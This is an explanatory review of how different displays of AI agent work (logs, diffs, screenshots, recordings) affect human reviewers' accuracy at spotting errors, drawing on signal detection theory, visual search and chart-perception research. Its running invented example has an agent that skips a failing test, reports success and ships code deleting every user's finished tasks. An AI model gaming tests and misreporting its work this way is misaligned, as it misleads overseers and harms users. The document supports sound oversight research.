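# Displaying AI Work So That Human Reviewers Can Spot Its Errors

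## What reviewers of AI work look at, and how their accuracy is measured

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in steps, such as running a command, reading the result and editing a file. In many settings, a person then decides whether to accept the work. The source record of that work is the full log, the files, the output of every tool and the results of every test. The reviewer often sees only a rendering of it, which is any form meant for a person to inspect, such as a diagram, a checklist, a recording or a diff (a display of what changed between two versions of a file). Different renderings of the same work may lead the same reviewer to different verdicts, and researchers in perception, software engineering and human-computer interaction have begun to measure how much the verdicts differ.

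In an invented example, a team asks an agent to add a button to its to-do list application to clear finished tasks. The agent writes the code and runs the existing tests, and one fails. It marks that test as "skip", runs the rest, and reports success when they pass. But the new code deletes every user's finished tasks, when it should delete only those of the person who pressed the button.

The reviewer could look at the agent's log, plan, diff or screen recording. The log includes the failed test and the step that switched it off, among several hundred other lines. The plan looks sensible because the agent wrote it before the trouble began. The diff contains the skipped test and a database command that doesn't limit whose tasks it deletes, so a reviewer who reads and understands those lines can catch the fault. The recording shows the agent pressing the button in a browser and the finished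 tasks disappearing, but with one user logged in, a correct program would look the same.

### Why review has become the bottleneck

The wider research problem is scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines this as reliable supervision that stays effective after AI models reach broadly human-level performance. It is hard because the supervisor may lack knowledge or skills that the model has, so they cannot simply check each answer against their own.

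In software teams, the first shortage has been time to read code. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that this is because agents write code faster than senior engineers can read it. Previously, senior engineers read code faster than junior engineers could write it, so review kept pace without anyone planning for it.

According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), the code-hosting site GitHub reported that in June 2026 agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests (proposed sets of changes that wait for approval) a month. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that at Meta, the number of significant lines in each change landed by a person rose 106% in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose 51%. If both figures count the same changes, each developer now sends roughly three times as much code to review.

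In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They estimated that successive generations of AI coding tools together raised the number of commits (saved changes) by 180%, but the number of releases (the versions that reach users) by only 30%. They attribute the gap to human bottlenecks later in the process, including review.

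Some reviewers struggle to keep up with the volume of code and review it less thoroughly than they want to. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who answered, 56% said keeping up with the volume had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. Compared with before AI-assisted authoring, 47% said they more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, and 19% said they did so less often. Anthropic, which sells a code review product, describes the same problem in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026): code output per engineer rose 200% in a year, and many pull requests were only skimmed.

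One response is to have AI do the reviewing too. Most of the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed already use AI for review, but they reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who don't. This is probably because overloaded people turn to the tool, so it is weak evidence on whether the tool helps. Another response is to remove human review. The company StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review code at all, while the Debian project's guidelines require human review of everything. How to display the work matters to teams whose practice is closer to Debian's, and to anyone who audits the others.

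### The case for looking instead of reading

The best-known argument for visual checking comes from *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a June 2025 talk by Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla. Karpathy observed that when people work with AI, the AI usually generates and the person verifies, so it helps to make that loop fast. He argued that a graphical interface does this by using the "computer vision GPU" in everyone's head. A GPU is a chip that performs many similar calculations at once, much as people take in a whole scene at once but have to read words in order. He called reading text "effortful". His example was a diff, which shows changes in red and green. He said it is easier to look at the colored change and press a key to accept it than to read a description of it and type a reply.

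Two details of the talk complicate the argument. A red and green diff shows the reviewer where the changes are, but the reviewer must still read the text to find out whether they are right. In the to-do application, the faulty database command would appear in the same green as every correct new line. Karpathy also advised keeping changes small as well as using better interfaces, because a 1,000-line diff leaves him as the bottleneck however quickly it arrives. A team that adopts both habits at once and finds more bugs will not know which one helped.

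Google built a similar idea into Antigravity, a development platform it launched in November 2025. Google (2025) wrote that scrolling through an agent's raw tool calls is tedious, so the agent makes Artifacts for the reviewer to check instead: task lists, implementation plans, screenshots and browser recordings. These are meant to let the user verify the agent's logic "at a glance".

Google's tutorial *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE* describes what the agent produces at each stage of its work. Before coding, the agent writes a plan and a task list, which the user can comment on as in a shared document. During coding, it produces diffs. Afterwards, it starts the application, tries it out and writes a walkthrough, which may include a screenshot or a recording. According to the tutorial, the user can also accept all the code changes without looking at the details.

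Neither Karpathy nor Google offered measurements, so their claims are best treated as hypotheses. Karpathy's can be stated as the hypothesis that reviewers who see work in graphical form judge it faster than reviewers who read it, and at least as well. An experimenter can test this by giving the same outputs, some with known faults, to two comparable groups, one in each form. Google made a stronger claim, that screenshots and walkthroughs provide the "necessary and sufficient context" for validating the agent's work. A single fault that leaves no mark in them refutes sufficiency, and the delete button is such a fault. Antigravity users also have the diff, but those who take Google's claim literally and check only the recording risk missing such faults.

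### Speed, accuracy and confidence

A display can change how long a review takes, how often the reviewer reaches the right verdict, and how confident the reviewer is in that verdict. Karpathy's argument is mainly about speed. Google promised easy review and trust, which is a form of confidence. In either case the team needs accurate reviews, and faster or more confident reviews are not necessarily more accurate.

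Some experiments find improvement on every measure. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested VibeTrace, a visual display of an agent's trace (the step-by-step record of what it did), against the ordinary logs of a coding agent called OpenCode. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about what the agent had done in ten real coding sessions, where it went wrong, and why. They got 95% right and took an average of 44.0 seconds per question with VibeTrace, compared with 76% and 99.7 seconds with the logs. Both differences are large, but participants who were asked where the agent went wrong could infer that it had, a hint that reviewers don't get in real work.

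An interface can also raise reviewers' confidence without improving much else. In the three user studies behind *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors when they had a standard list of the agent's steps. The researchers then built a new interface to help them, and it increased confidence, "especially when users were wrong". They suspect that one cause was a column of green checkmarks beside requirements that the interface had wrongly confirmed. This could do harm in real work, because a reviewer who feels sure may see no reason to open the log.

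Reviewers' answers about whether a tool helps them show how confident they are, not how accurate they are. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of the developers who answered the question said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews. They may be right, but nobody checked the reviews against known faults.

### Faults that leave nothing to see

Some errors appear in the display, but the reviewer doesn't notice or understand them, as with the skipped test in the diff. A better layout, a colour or a label might help.

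Other errors are absent from the display. One cause is a rendering that leaves out something in the source record, as the recording leaves out the failed test. Summaries can also do this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* notes that grouping an agent's steps shortens a trace but can hide errors in execution. The solution is a rendering that keeps everything that matters to the decision. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) therefore starts a step earlier than most user studies and examines what an agent's own summary contains, rather than what the reader does with it.

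The work itself can also lack something. If nobody wrote a test with two users logged in, even a perfectly faithful display of the agent's logs, diffs and recordings won't contain one. The reviewer has to know to expect such a test from a specification, a checklist or experience. Reviewers often encounter such gaps. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 40% said that pull requests lacked evidence of adequate testing at least half the time. AI may not be to blame, since 34% found this more common than before and another 34% found it less common.

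*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction in a work-sample test for people who use AI assistants. In some questions, the candidate has to check an AI draft into which the test's software has inserted errors. Some errors are unsupported additions, which the source material does not contain, and others are omissions of relevant content. A candidate can see an addition in the draft and look it up, but to find an omission, the candidate has to go through the source and work out what the draft should have included.

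### Hit rate, false alarm rate, sensitivity and criterion

Suppose a team wants to compare two displays, A and B. It takes 100 agent outputs, 20 known to be faulty and 80 known to be sound, and has a reviewer flag the ones that look wrong. The reviewer flags 12 faulty and 8 sound outputs with display A, and 16 faulty and 24 sound outputs with display B. Display B leads to four more catches, but also to 16 more false alarms.

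The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer flags, here 60% with display A and 80% with display B. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly flags, here 10% with A and 30% with B. The hit rate alone is not enough to rank displays, because a reviewer could reach 100% with any display by flagging every output.

Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of perception, separates the two things that are mixed up in a hit rate. It assumes that each output arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Faulty outputs arouse more on average, but the amounts vary, so the two groups form overlapping bell curves. The criterion is the amount of suspicion at which the reviewer starts to flag. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues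 (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, give the usual formulas, where H is the hit rate, FA is the false alarm rate, and z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

For display A, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 1.53. The criterion c is zero when it lies halfway between the curves, positive when the reviewer is slow to flag, and negative when the reviewer is quick to flag.

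| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs flagged, of 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Sound outputs flagged, of 80 | 8 | 24 |
| Hit rate | 60% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 30% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.53 | 1.37 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.51 | −0.16 |

Display B did not help the reviewer tell faulty outputs from sound ones. The reviewer caught more faulty outputs with B only because they flagged outputs more readily. If they had accepted 24 false alarms with display A, the model predicts about 17 catches, one more than with B. This doesn't establish that A is better, because with so few faulty outputs, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.35, and a gap of 0.16 could easily be chance. The shift in criterion is much larger relative to its standard error and is probably real.

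A team might still prefer what happened with B. Going from A to B means 4 fewer missed faults and 16 more false alarms, which is a good trade if a missed fault costs more than four times as much as a false alarm. For a button that deletes other people's data it surely does. But the team could get that trade by telling reviewers to flag more readily, without buying a new display. Peh and colleagues give the general rule: the best criterion depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. (How common errors are, their prevalence, also changes how people search.)

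The percentage of correct judgments is a poor substitute for these measures. The reviewer judged 84 outputs correctly with display A and 72 with display B. Someone who accepted all 100 without looking would judge 80 correctly, more than the reviewer did with B, but would catch no errors.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed signal detection theory as a framework for human oversight of AI in general, covering unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. The theory separates the ability to tell two things apart (d′) from the tendency to favour one answer (the criterion). This separation mattered in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), an experiment on a course that taught people to recognise AI-generated images using 50 generated images and only 7 real ones. After the training, d′ had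 risen by 0.36, while the criterion had moved only slightly, by an amount that chance could explain. So the participants had become better at telling the images apart, rather than just answering "AI" more often, as the mix of images could have encouraged them to do.

Reviewers can miss errors because they are reluctant to report them, as well as because they fail to see them. In one experiment by Nartker and colleagues, 71% of people who were shown an unexpected object said they had noticed something unusual, as did 7% of those who were shown none. This gives a criterion (c) of 0.45, a clear bias towards answering "no". A code reviewer who half-notices something odd and does not want to hold up a colleague may behave the same way. If so, giving reviewers permission to raise doubts would help more than a new display.

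To measure a false alarm rate, an experimenter must include correct work that could tempt a reviewer to object. Peh and colleagues place true but surprising statements beside the planted errors, because a test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion". They also warn that a short test often produces a rate of 0% or 100%, for which the z-score is infinite. The standard fix is to add half a case to each count. A flag still counts as a hit if the reviewer raised it for the wrong reason, so careful experimenters also ask reviewers where the fault is.

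Measuring reviewers' accuracy requires an answer key. Bowman and colleagues describe a way to get one, called sandwiching, in which people without expertise try to get reliable work out of a model that knows more than they do, and experts judge the result only at the end. Their first experiment used existing exam questions with known answers instead of experts. Participants who could chat with an unreliable model outscored the model by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided attempts by up to 36. Studies of displays can get an answer key more easily by planting faults, but these may be easier or harder to spot than the ones agents really make.

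The key should also record which faults each display shows. Suppose that 5 of the 20 faults are not visible in display A, and that the reviewer misses all five but catches 12 of the other 15. The reviewer's d′ is 1.53 across all 20 faults and 2.12 for the 15 visible ones. Reporting only the 1.53 would understate the reviewer's ability, and the designer would not learn that catching the other five faults requires a different display or a check of the log.

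## Laboratory experiments on what the eye finds and misses

Karpathy's argument for graphical displays depends on people being able to take in a whole scene at once. In decades of experiments, mostly with letters, shapes and photographs, psychologists have found that this is true for only a few visual properties, such as colour. For most other things, people have to inspect a few items at a time, and they sometimes look straight at a target without noticing it.

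### Visual search and pop-out

In a visual search experiment, a participant looks for a target among other items, called distractors, and presses one key if the target is there and another if it isn't. The experimenter varies the number of items and plots response time against that number. The slope of the line is the time each extra item adds. If the line is nearly flat, the target is about as quick to find in a crowded display as in a sparse one, which psychologists call pop-out.

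Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, gave six people cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters. The distractors were always brown Ts and green Xs. In one condition the target was either a blue letter or an S, so a single feature identified it. In the other the target was a green T, which shared its colour with the Xs and its shape with the brown Ts, so only the combination was unique.

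| Extra time per item | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Single feature (blue, or an S) | 3.1 ms | 25.1 ms |
| Combination (green T) | 28.7 ms | 67.1 ms |

On a 30-letter card, people took about 0.5 seconds to find the single-feature target and 1.3 seconds to find the green T, according to the fitted lines. When the card held only one letter, the green T took no longer, so it wasn't harder to recognise. The extra time came from checking the other letters. Each added letter increased search time roughly twice as much when the green T was absent as when it was present, as expected if people check letters one by one and find the target, on average, halfway through. Practice didn't remove the delay. Two participants continued for 1,664 trials and still took longer to search for the green T on cards with more letters.

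Treisman and Gelade concluded that the visual system registers simple features everywhere at once, but that people need to attend to each item to see how its features combine. Later experimenters found that people often locate combinations faster than this theory allows, because they use one feature to narrow the search. Wolfe (2021), in *Guided Search 6.0*, keeps much of the theory but drops its strict split between searching all items at once and searching them one at a time. In Wolfe's example, people look for a 2 among 5s, drawn as on a digital clock, and each extra digit adds about 43 ms to the search when the 2 is present. If they know that the 2 is purple, and only half the digits are purple, they can ignore the other half, which should halve the time added per digit.

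A display can help reviewers find a fault without making it pop out. If a diff marks 40 lines of a 1,000-line file and the fault is in one of them, the reviewer can skip the other 96% of the file but still has to read those 40 lines. But if the change has broken an unmarked line, the marks lead the reviewer away from the fault.

### Why a wrong operator does not pop out

Wolfe and Horowitz (2017), in *Five Factors That Guide Attention in Visual Search*, estimate that only about two dozen attributes can guide attention. They class colour, motion, orientation and size as undoubted guides, shape, curvature and closure as probable ones, and letter identity as doubtful. Semantic category (such as animal or artefact), threat and the searcher's own name probably don't guide attention. When people search for the highest number in a display, the appearance of the digits guides their attention rather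 than the numbers' values.

The difference also has to be large. People can see that a line tilts half a degree from vertical, but according to Wolfe, a line draws attention only if its tilt differs from its neighbours' by roughly 10 to 15 degrees.

Suppose a program should admit users aged 18 and over, but an agent writes `age > 18` instead of `age >= 18`. A larger font wouldn't solve the problem, because the same `>` is correct on other lines. It is wrong here only because of what the program is supposed to do, which the line doesn't show. Wrong operators therefore share no visual feature that could guide a search. Neither do false claims, since "all tests passed" looks the same whether or not the tests passed.

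Something other than the reviewer's eye therefore has to find the suspicious place first and mark it with colour, size or position. For example, if a test case with an 18-year-old user fails, the display turns the line red and the reviewer sees it immediately. If nobody wrote that test, the line stays grey. Reviewers can find faults quickly this way, but only the faults that the tests detect.

Too many marks also make each one harder to spot. Wolfe and Horowitz's two basic rules are that an item stands out more when it differs more from the distractors and when the distractors are more alike. By both rules, a single red line among grey ones stands out more than a red line among sixty warnings in five colours.

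### Comparing two versions

Reviewers often compare a screen before and after an agent's change. People are surprisingly bad at noticing such differences, a failure known as change blindness. In *To See or Not to See*, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) alternated two versions of a photograph in which one large object vanished, moved or changed colour. Each image appeared for 240 ms, followed by an 80 ms blank. Participants knew that something would change and pressed a key when they saw it.

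| Display | Average alternations needed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| With blanks, change in a minor part of the scene | 17.1 | 10.9 s |
| With blanks, change in a main part | 7.3 | 4.7 s |
| Without blanks | 1.4 | 0.9 s |

A part of the scene counted as "main" if at least three of five other people had mentioned it when describing the scene, and as "minor" if none had. Changes to minor parts took more than twice as long to find as changes to main parts, even though they were over 20% larger in area.

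Rensink and colleagues explain the results in terms of motion. Normally a change causes a flicker at one spot, which draws attention there. A blank between the two versions makes the whole picture flicker, so people have to compare the versions part by part. Showing each version for longer barely helped. Naming the changed object beforehand helped a great deal, so the changes were not simply hard to see.

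A reviewer who closes one screenshot and opens another sees a blank between them. Side-by-side images produce no flicker, and the reviewer's eyes have to jump between them. Rensink and colleagues didn't test that layout, but they argue that eye movements hide changes much as blanks do, so it probably isn't much better. Swapping the images in the same place without a gap should work well if they line up. But if the agent has added a banner that pushes everything down by 40 pixels, the whole page moves and the reviewer has to search again. Having software compare the images and outline the differences is safer, and it serves the same purpose as naming the changed object.

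### Unexpected objects in plain view

People can also miss an object that is visible throughout if they are attending to something else, which is called inattentional blindness. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024) found five papers that tested for it in radiology. In the best known, Drew, Võ and Wolfe's *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules, small lumps that may be cancer. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 didn't report it, and eye tracking showed most of those 20 had looked directly at it.

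Some of the 20 may have half-noticed the gorilla and not reported it, as participants did in the experiments by Nartker and colleagues. Even so, where a reviewer looked is poor evidence of what they saw. A tool that records which files a reviewer opened, or how long each was on screen, can't show that the reviewer checked them.

Expertise may make people more likely to miss what they aren't looking for. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in fingerprints and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss it when it was large. The researchers don't regard this as a flaw, because experts learn to ignore irrelevant details and the gorilla was largely irrelevant to matching the prints.

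That defence is weaker for AI work. If an agent asked to add a button also changes the login settings, a reviewer concentrating on the button may filter out the most important line in the diff. A separate list of everything the agent changed outside its task might help by giving the reviewer a reason to look for such changes. None of these gorilla experiments tested this kind of remedy.

### When errors are rare

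In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Their participants searched images somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) used a similar design. Twenty people looked for tools among pictures of toys, clothing, birds, fruit and vegetables. Only half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

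| Share of images with a target | Targets missed, no corrections | Targets missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

The left-hand column repeats the 2005 result. The right-hand column suggests that many misses happen because people get into a rhythm of answering "no" and realise a moment too late that they saw a tool. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence has no effect once people can correct themselves. That conclusion is too strong, because misses still went from 4% to 10%, and with ten people per group, a real effect of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

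Slips can't be the only cause. In Wolfe's model, a signal to give up builds during each search, and the search ends when the signal reaches a threshold. Experience adjusts the threshold, so someone who rarely finds anything may learn to stop sooner. When targets are rare, people also tend to need stronger evidence before calling an unclear item a target (a shift in criterion). Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people's searches at 10% and 50% prevalence, and their paper's title gives a newer explanation: *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

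Suppose a reviewer inspects 1,000 agent actions, of which 10 (1%) are wrong. At the 2005 rate for that prevalence, the reviewer would miss 3 of the 10 on average, compared with 0.7 at the rate for common targets. If each error is equally and independently likely to be missed, the lower prevalence reduces the chance of catching all ten from 48% to about 3%.

Reviewers could do worse if the ten errors are all of different kinds. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Ten unrelated errors in 1,000 actions have a prevalence of 0.1% each, so a reviewer who matched the players' 27% rate would catch about three. The comparison is rough, because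 players may also have been less familiar with the rarest items.

Prevalence depends on what counts as an item. If the 1,000 actions belong to 20 sessions and the errors fall in 10 of those sessions, half the sessions contain an error. A reviewer who gives one verdict per session might be more alert than one who approves every action separately, but would have to search 50 actions for each verdict.

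### Missing the second fault

Finding one fault can make people miss the next. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* notes that radiologists who have noticed one abnormality in an image may be less likely to notice others. Radiologists call this "satisfaction of search" because one explanation is that they feel they have finished. Two other possible explanations are that people go on to look for things that resemble what they have just found, and that keeping the first target in mind leaves less attention for the rest.

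All three could happen in the to-do application from the previous section. A reviewer who spots the skipped test has a good reason to send the work back, and may stop there. If they continue, they may look for more skipped tests. When the agent returns with the test restored, the reviewer may check only that repair and miss the command that deletes everyone's finished tasks. A full second review after the repair is an obvious precaution, but it takes as much work as the first.

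### Attempts to reduce the misses

Most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have had disappointing results. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) summarises these attempts, several of which resemble things a software team might try.

| Remedy in the laboratory | Result | Similar step in reviewing AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Show people which areas they haven't looked at | No more thorough search, same effect | Mark the files that the reviewer hasn't opened |
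| Make people wait before answering | Effect remained | Disable the approve button for some seconds |
| Show half of the items at a time | Effect remained | Split a change into two parts |
| Film people while they search | Better detection overall, same effect | Record the reviewer's activity |
| Have two people search | Mixed results | Require two approvals |
| Ask which item looks most like a target | Effect disappeared | Ask for the most suspicious line |

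The last remedy is impractical at an airport because security staff would have to open every bag. When experimenters added a second question, whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect came back. Software teams may be able to use the version without the second question, since writing an extra test for the most suspicious line in every change takes little work compared with opening every suitcase.

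The most promising approach is to plant targets. Many countries require this in airports, where a system called Threat Image Projection inserts a picture of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was fake, and those who miss too many must take more training. Airports mainly use the system for training and monitoring, so its use doesn't by itself show that planted threats help screeners find real ones.

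In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students searched for a T among Ls. Mixing 50 planted targets, each followed by feedback, into 250 ordinary trials raised the hit rate on the ordinary trials. In a later experiment, which used eye tracking and had two possible targets, T and O, the hit rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. The students didn't look at more items, and still inspected only about 17 of 24 before answering that there was no target. But they looked sooner at items that resembled whichever target was planted more often. This fits another of the experiments, in which all the planted targets were of one kind and students became no better at finding the other kind.

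A team that plants skipped tests should therefore expect its reviewers to get better at finding skipped tests, and perhaps nothing else. It would also need to plant many of them. The eye-tracking experiment had one planted item for every three ordinary ones, so a reviewer of 1,000 actions would have to inspect 333 extra. If misses fell by about a quarter, as in the experiment, the reviewer would catch 0.7 more of the ten errors on average. Planting fewer, to estimate a reviewer's hit rate, seems a better use of the reviewer's time.

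Becker and colleagues interpret the gain as better sensitivity, because they found no significant rise in false alarms. But false alarms were so rare in their experiments that a rise from 1% to 1.8%, with the same gain in hits, would leave sensitivity (d′) unchanged. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that false alarms did rise in an earlier experiment, where only one of seven manipulations, bursts of common targets with feedback, improved detection.

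Medical results also give reason for caution. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting catch trials (cases with a known answer) did not improve sensitivity over having two readers. This is a demanding comparison, since a second reader is itself a safeguard. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports two further remedies, but false feedback would be hard to keep up in a real team, where reviewers eventually learn which changes broke. Computer prompts can also help radiologists, but they raise separate problems.

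### From letters and photographs to code

Participants in laboratory search experiments usually know the target in advance and can recognise it as soon as they attend to it. In code review, finding the right line may be easier than recognising that it is wrong. A reviewer can read `age > 18` carefully and approve it because they don't know that 18-year-olds should be included. Guiding the reviewer's attention better doesn't fix that, and search experiments can't measure how often it happens.

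Fleck and Mitroff's participants also worked faster, taking under three seconds per image, whereas radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large study in which prevalence had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy, although later researchers did find the effect in radiologists. Kosovicheva, in *Guided Search 6.0 has been released*, likewise writes that more work is needed to learn how well laboratory results apply to long, difficult searches. The miss rates above are probably more relevant to someone approving short agent actions in quick succession than to someone spending an hour on one pull request.

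Low prevalence may have the opposite effect on some judgments. In 2018, Levari and colleagues found that when examples of a category become rare, people stretch the category to include milder cases. A reviewer who rarely sees a serious fault might start to reject harmless code for its style. Experiments on sorting single items suggest that which effect occurs depends partly on whether people get feedback, and reviewers of AI work often get it late or never.

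None of the prevalence experiments described above, including those from 2026, used code, agent logs or other AI output. The time needed for review may be one reason. Fleck and Mitroff could show each person 1,000 images, 20 of them with a target, in a session of about 80 minutes. An experiment with 20 faulty pull requests at 1% prevalence would need 2,000 in total, and one reviewer spending five minutes on each would take about four working weeks.

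## Chart experiments and visual maps of many agent runs

To judge an agent's work, a reviewer often has to connect facts that are far apart in its log. In the to-do application, the failed test might be on line 140, the step that disabled it on line 212 and the report of success on line 600. A reviewer who has forgotten line 140 will probably believe the report. A diagram could show all three together. Researchers have studied when diagrams help in this way since the 1980s, first with physics problems, business charts and computer programs, and recently with maps of thousands of agent actions.

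### Why a diagram can save work

*Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) defines two ways in which displays can be equivalent. Two displays are informationally equivalent if a person could rebuild each from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, anything that is quick and easy to infer from one is also quick and easy to infer from the other. A text and a diagram can therefore contain the same information, yet one can take much more work to use.

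In one of Larkin and Simon's examples, two weights hang from ropes that run over three pulleys, and the task is to find the ratio of the weights when nothing moves. They wrote the problem as a list of short statements, such as "weight 1 hangs from rope p", and then arranged the same statements by location, as in a drawing. Either way, the same laws of physics give the answer in seven steps (the second weight is five times the first). With the list, the solver has to examine 138 items to find the ones each step needs. With the drawing, the solver hardly has to search, because the next rope or pulley is always at the same place or an adjacent one.

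Diagrams can also reduce how much readers have to infer. If someone draws two lines crossing a pair of parallel lines, all the angles and triangles appear on the page, even if they weren't mentioned in the text.

This was an analysis of two computer models, not an experiment on people. The figure of 138 depends on the solver going through the list in order, whereas a reviewer can search a log for the word "skip". Larkin and Simon also warn that a diagram helps only people who know how to draw conclusions from it, and only if it groups the right things together. A flowchart that shows the agent's steps in chronological order would leave the failed test as far from the report of success as the log does.

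### Matching the display to the question

Iris Vessey's 1991 theory of cognitive fit is about which display suits which question. A graph emphasises relationships, such as whether spending is rising, and a table emphasises exact values, such as how much someone spent in May. The theory predicts that people answer faster and more accurately when the display and the question emphasise the same kind of information, because they don't have to translate between them.

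Vessey and Galletta (1991), in *Cognitive Fit*, tested this prediction on 128 MBA students. The students saw a year's deposits and withdrawals as a graph or a table (*Decision making with visualizations* reproduces examples) and answered questions about relationships or exact values. As predicted, they did markedly better with tables on questions about exact values. But they were also more accurate with tables on questions about relationships, where graphs were expected to help more.

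In Dennis and Carte's *Using Geographical Information Systems for Decision Making* (1998), people with a map made faster and more accurate decisions than people with a table when the task depended on which areas bordered each other. When borders didn't matter, people with the map were still faster, but less accurate. The researchers concluded that few of them made the effort to work out the numbers behind the map. A team that measured only speed would have chosen the map for both tasks.

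Bačić and Henry (2018), in *Task-Representation Fit’s Impact on Cognitive Effort*, found more than 50 papers on the theory, many supportive and some contradictory. In their own experiment with 68 people, a good match between task and representation affected mental effort only in the more complex tasks. Effort affected how long people took but not how accurate they were.

The theory suggests offering reviewers of agent work more than one display. A graph of past runs can show whether an agent deleted more files than usual, but the reviewer needs a list of the deleted files to check that they were the right ones.

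### Programs drawn as diagrams

Around 1990, Green, Petre and Bellamy compared ordinary program text with LabVIEW, a language in which people program by wiring boxes together. *Visual Depiction of Decision Statements* (Kiper, Auernheimer and Ames, 1997) describes the experiment. Five people with at least six months' experience of LabVIEW answered 16 questions about small sets of rules for decisions such as whether to grill, boil, fry or roast something that is leafy but not green. In half of the questions they worked out the outcome from given conditions, and in the other half they worked out which conditions led to a given outcome. The rules appeared in two textual and two graphical notations.

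*Cognitive Factors in Programming with Diagrams*, by Blackwell, Whitley and colleagues, reports that people took twice as long with the graphical notations. They made few errors in either form, so the graphical notations mainly slowed them down. The researchers had expected one notation of each kind to suit forward questions and the other to suit backward ones. Matching the notation to the question did matter, as in Vessey's theory, but less than expected.

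Five people is a very small sample. Green and Petre's follow-up, *When Visual Programs are Harder to Read than Textual Programs* (1992), added electronics designers, who knew circuit diagrams well. According to Arab's (2017) class slides on the paper, a second task asked people to judge whether two programs shown side by side were the same. They were fastest with two texts and slowest with two diagrams. Green and Petre attribute this to "knots" in the diagrams, which the text did not have and which made the diagrams harder to scan. Reviewers do something similar when they compare an old version of a program with a new one.

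Kiper and colleagues repeated the original experiment with nine programmers who had little or no experience of LabVIEW.

| Notation | Mean response time |
|---|---|
| Circuit-style diagram | 193.0 s |
| Nested boxes | 106.9 s |
| Text, conditions first | 66.8 s |
| Text, outcome first | 57.2 s |

Unfamiliarity with LabVIEW may explain some of this gap, but it can't explain the original result. Kiper and colleagues then changed the circuit-style diagram so that clicking on an outcome coloured the wires leading to it, which left programmers less to trace by eye. A second group of programmers took 92.2 seconds with this version, or 104.2 after correcting for their greater speed in general. That is 46% less than the first group took, though still slower than with text.

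Flowcharts have helped programmers in some experiments but not in others. Blackwell and colleagues describe a 1989 study by Scanlan in which programming students understood branching rules faster and more accurately from flowcharts than from text. But when Curtis and colleagues tested professional programmers on a wider range of work, including debugging and modifying programs, concise structured text usually worked at least as well. Branching layouts helped mainly when the order in which the program ran its steps mattered.

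In the to-do application, a reviewer needs to know what must be true of a task for the new command to delete it. The reviewer can answer this backward question better from the text of the command than from a flowchart of the agent's steps.

### Which marks people read accurately

When a chart shows amounts, its designer has to choose how to represent them. In *Graphical Perception* (1984), the statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill asked about 50 people to look at two marked parts of a chart and judge what percentage the smaller was of the larger. Errors were 1.4 to 2.5 times as large when people compared lengths as when they compared positions on a common scale. They were about twice as large when people compared angles, as in a pie chart. Cleveland and McGill ranked the ways of showing an amount from most to least accurate:

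| Rank | The amount appears as | Example: files deleted in each agent run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Position on a common scale | Dots along one axis |
| 2 | Position on separate, identical scales | Dots in separate small charts |
| 3 | Length, direction or angle | Stacked bars or pie slices |
| 4 | Area | Bubbles |
| 5 | Volume or curvature | Three-dimensional blocks |
| 6 | Shading or colour saturation | Darker and lighter cells |

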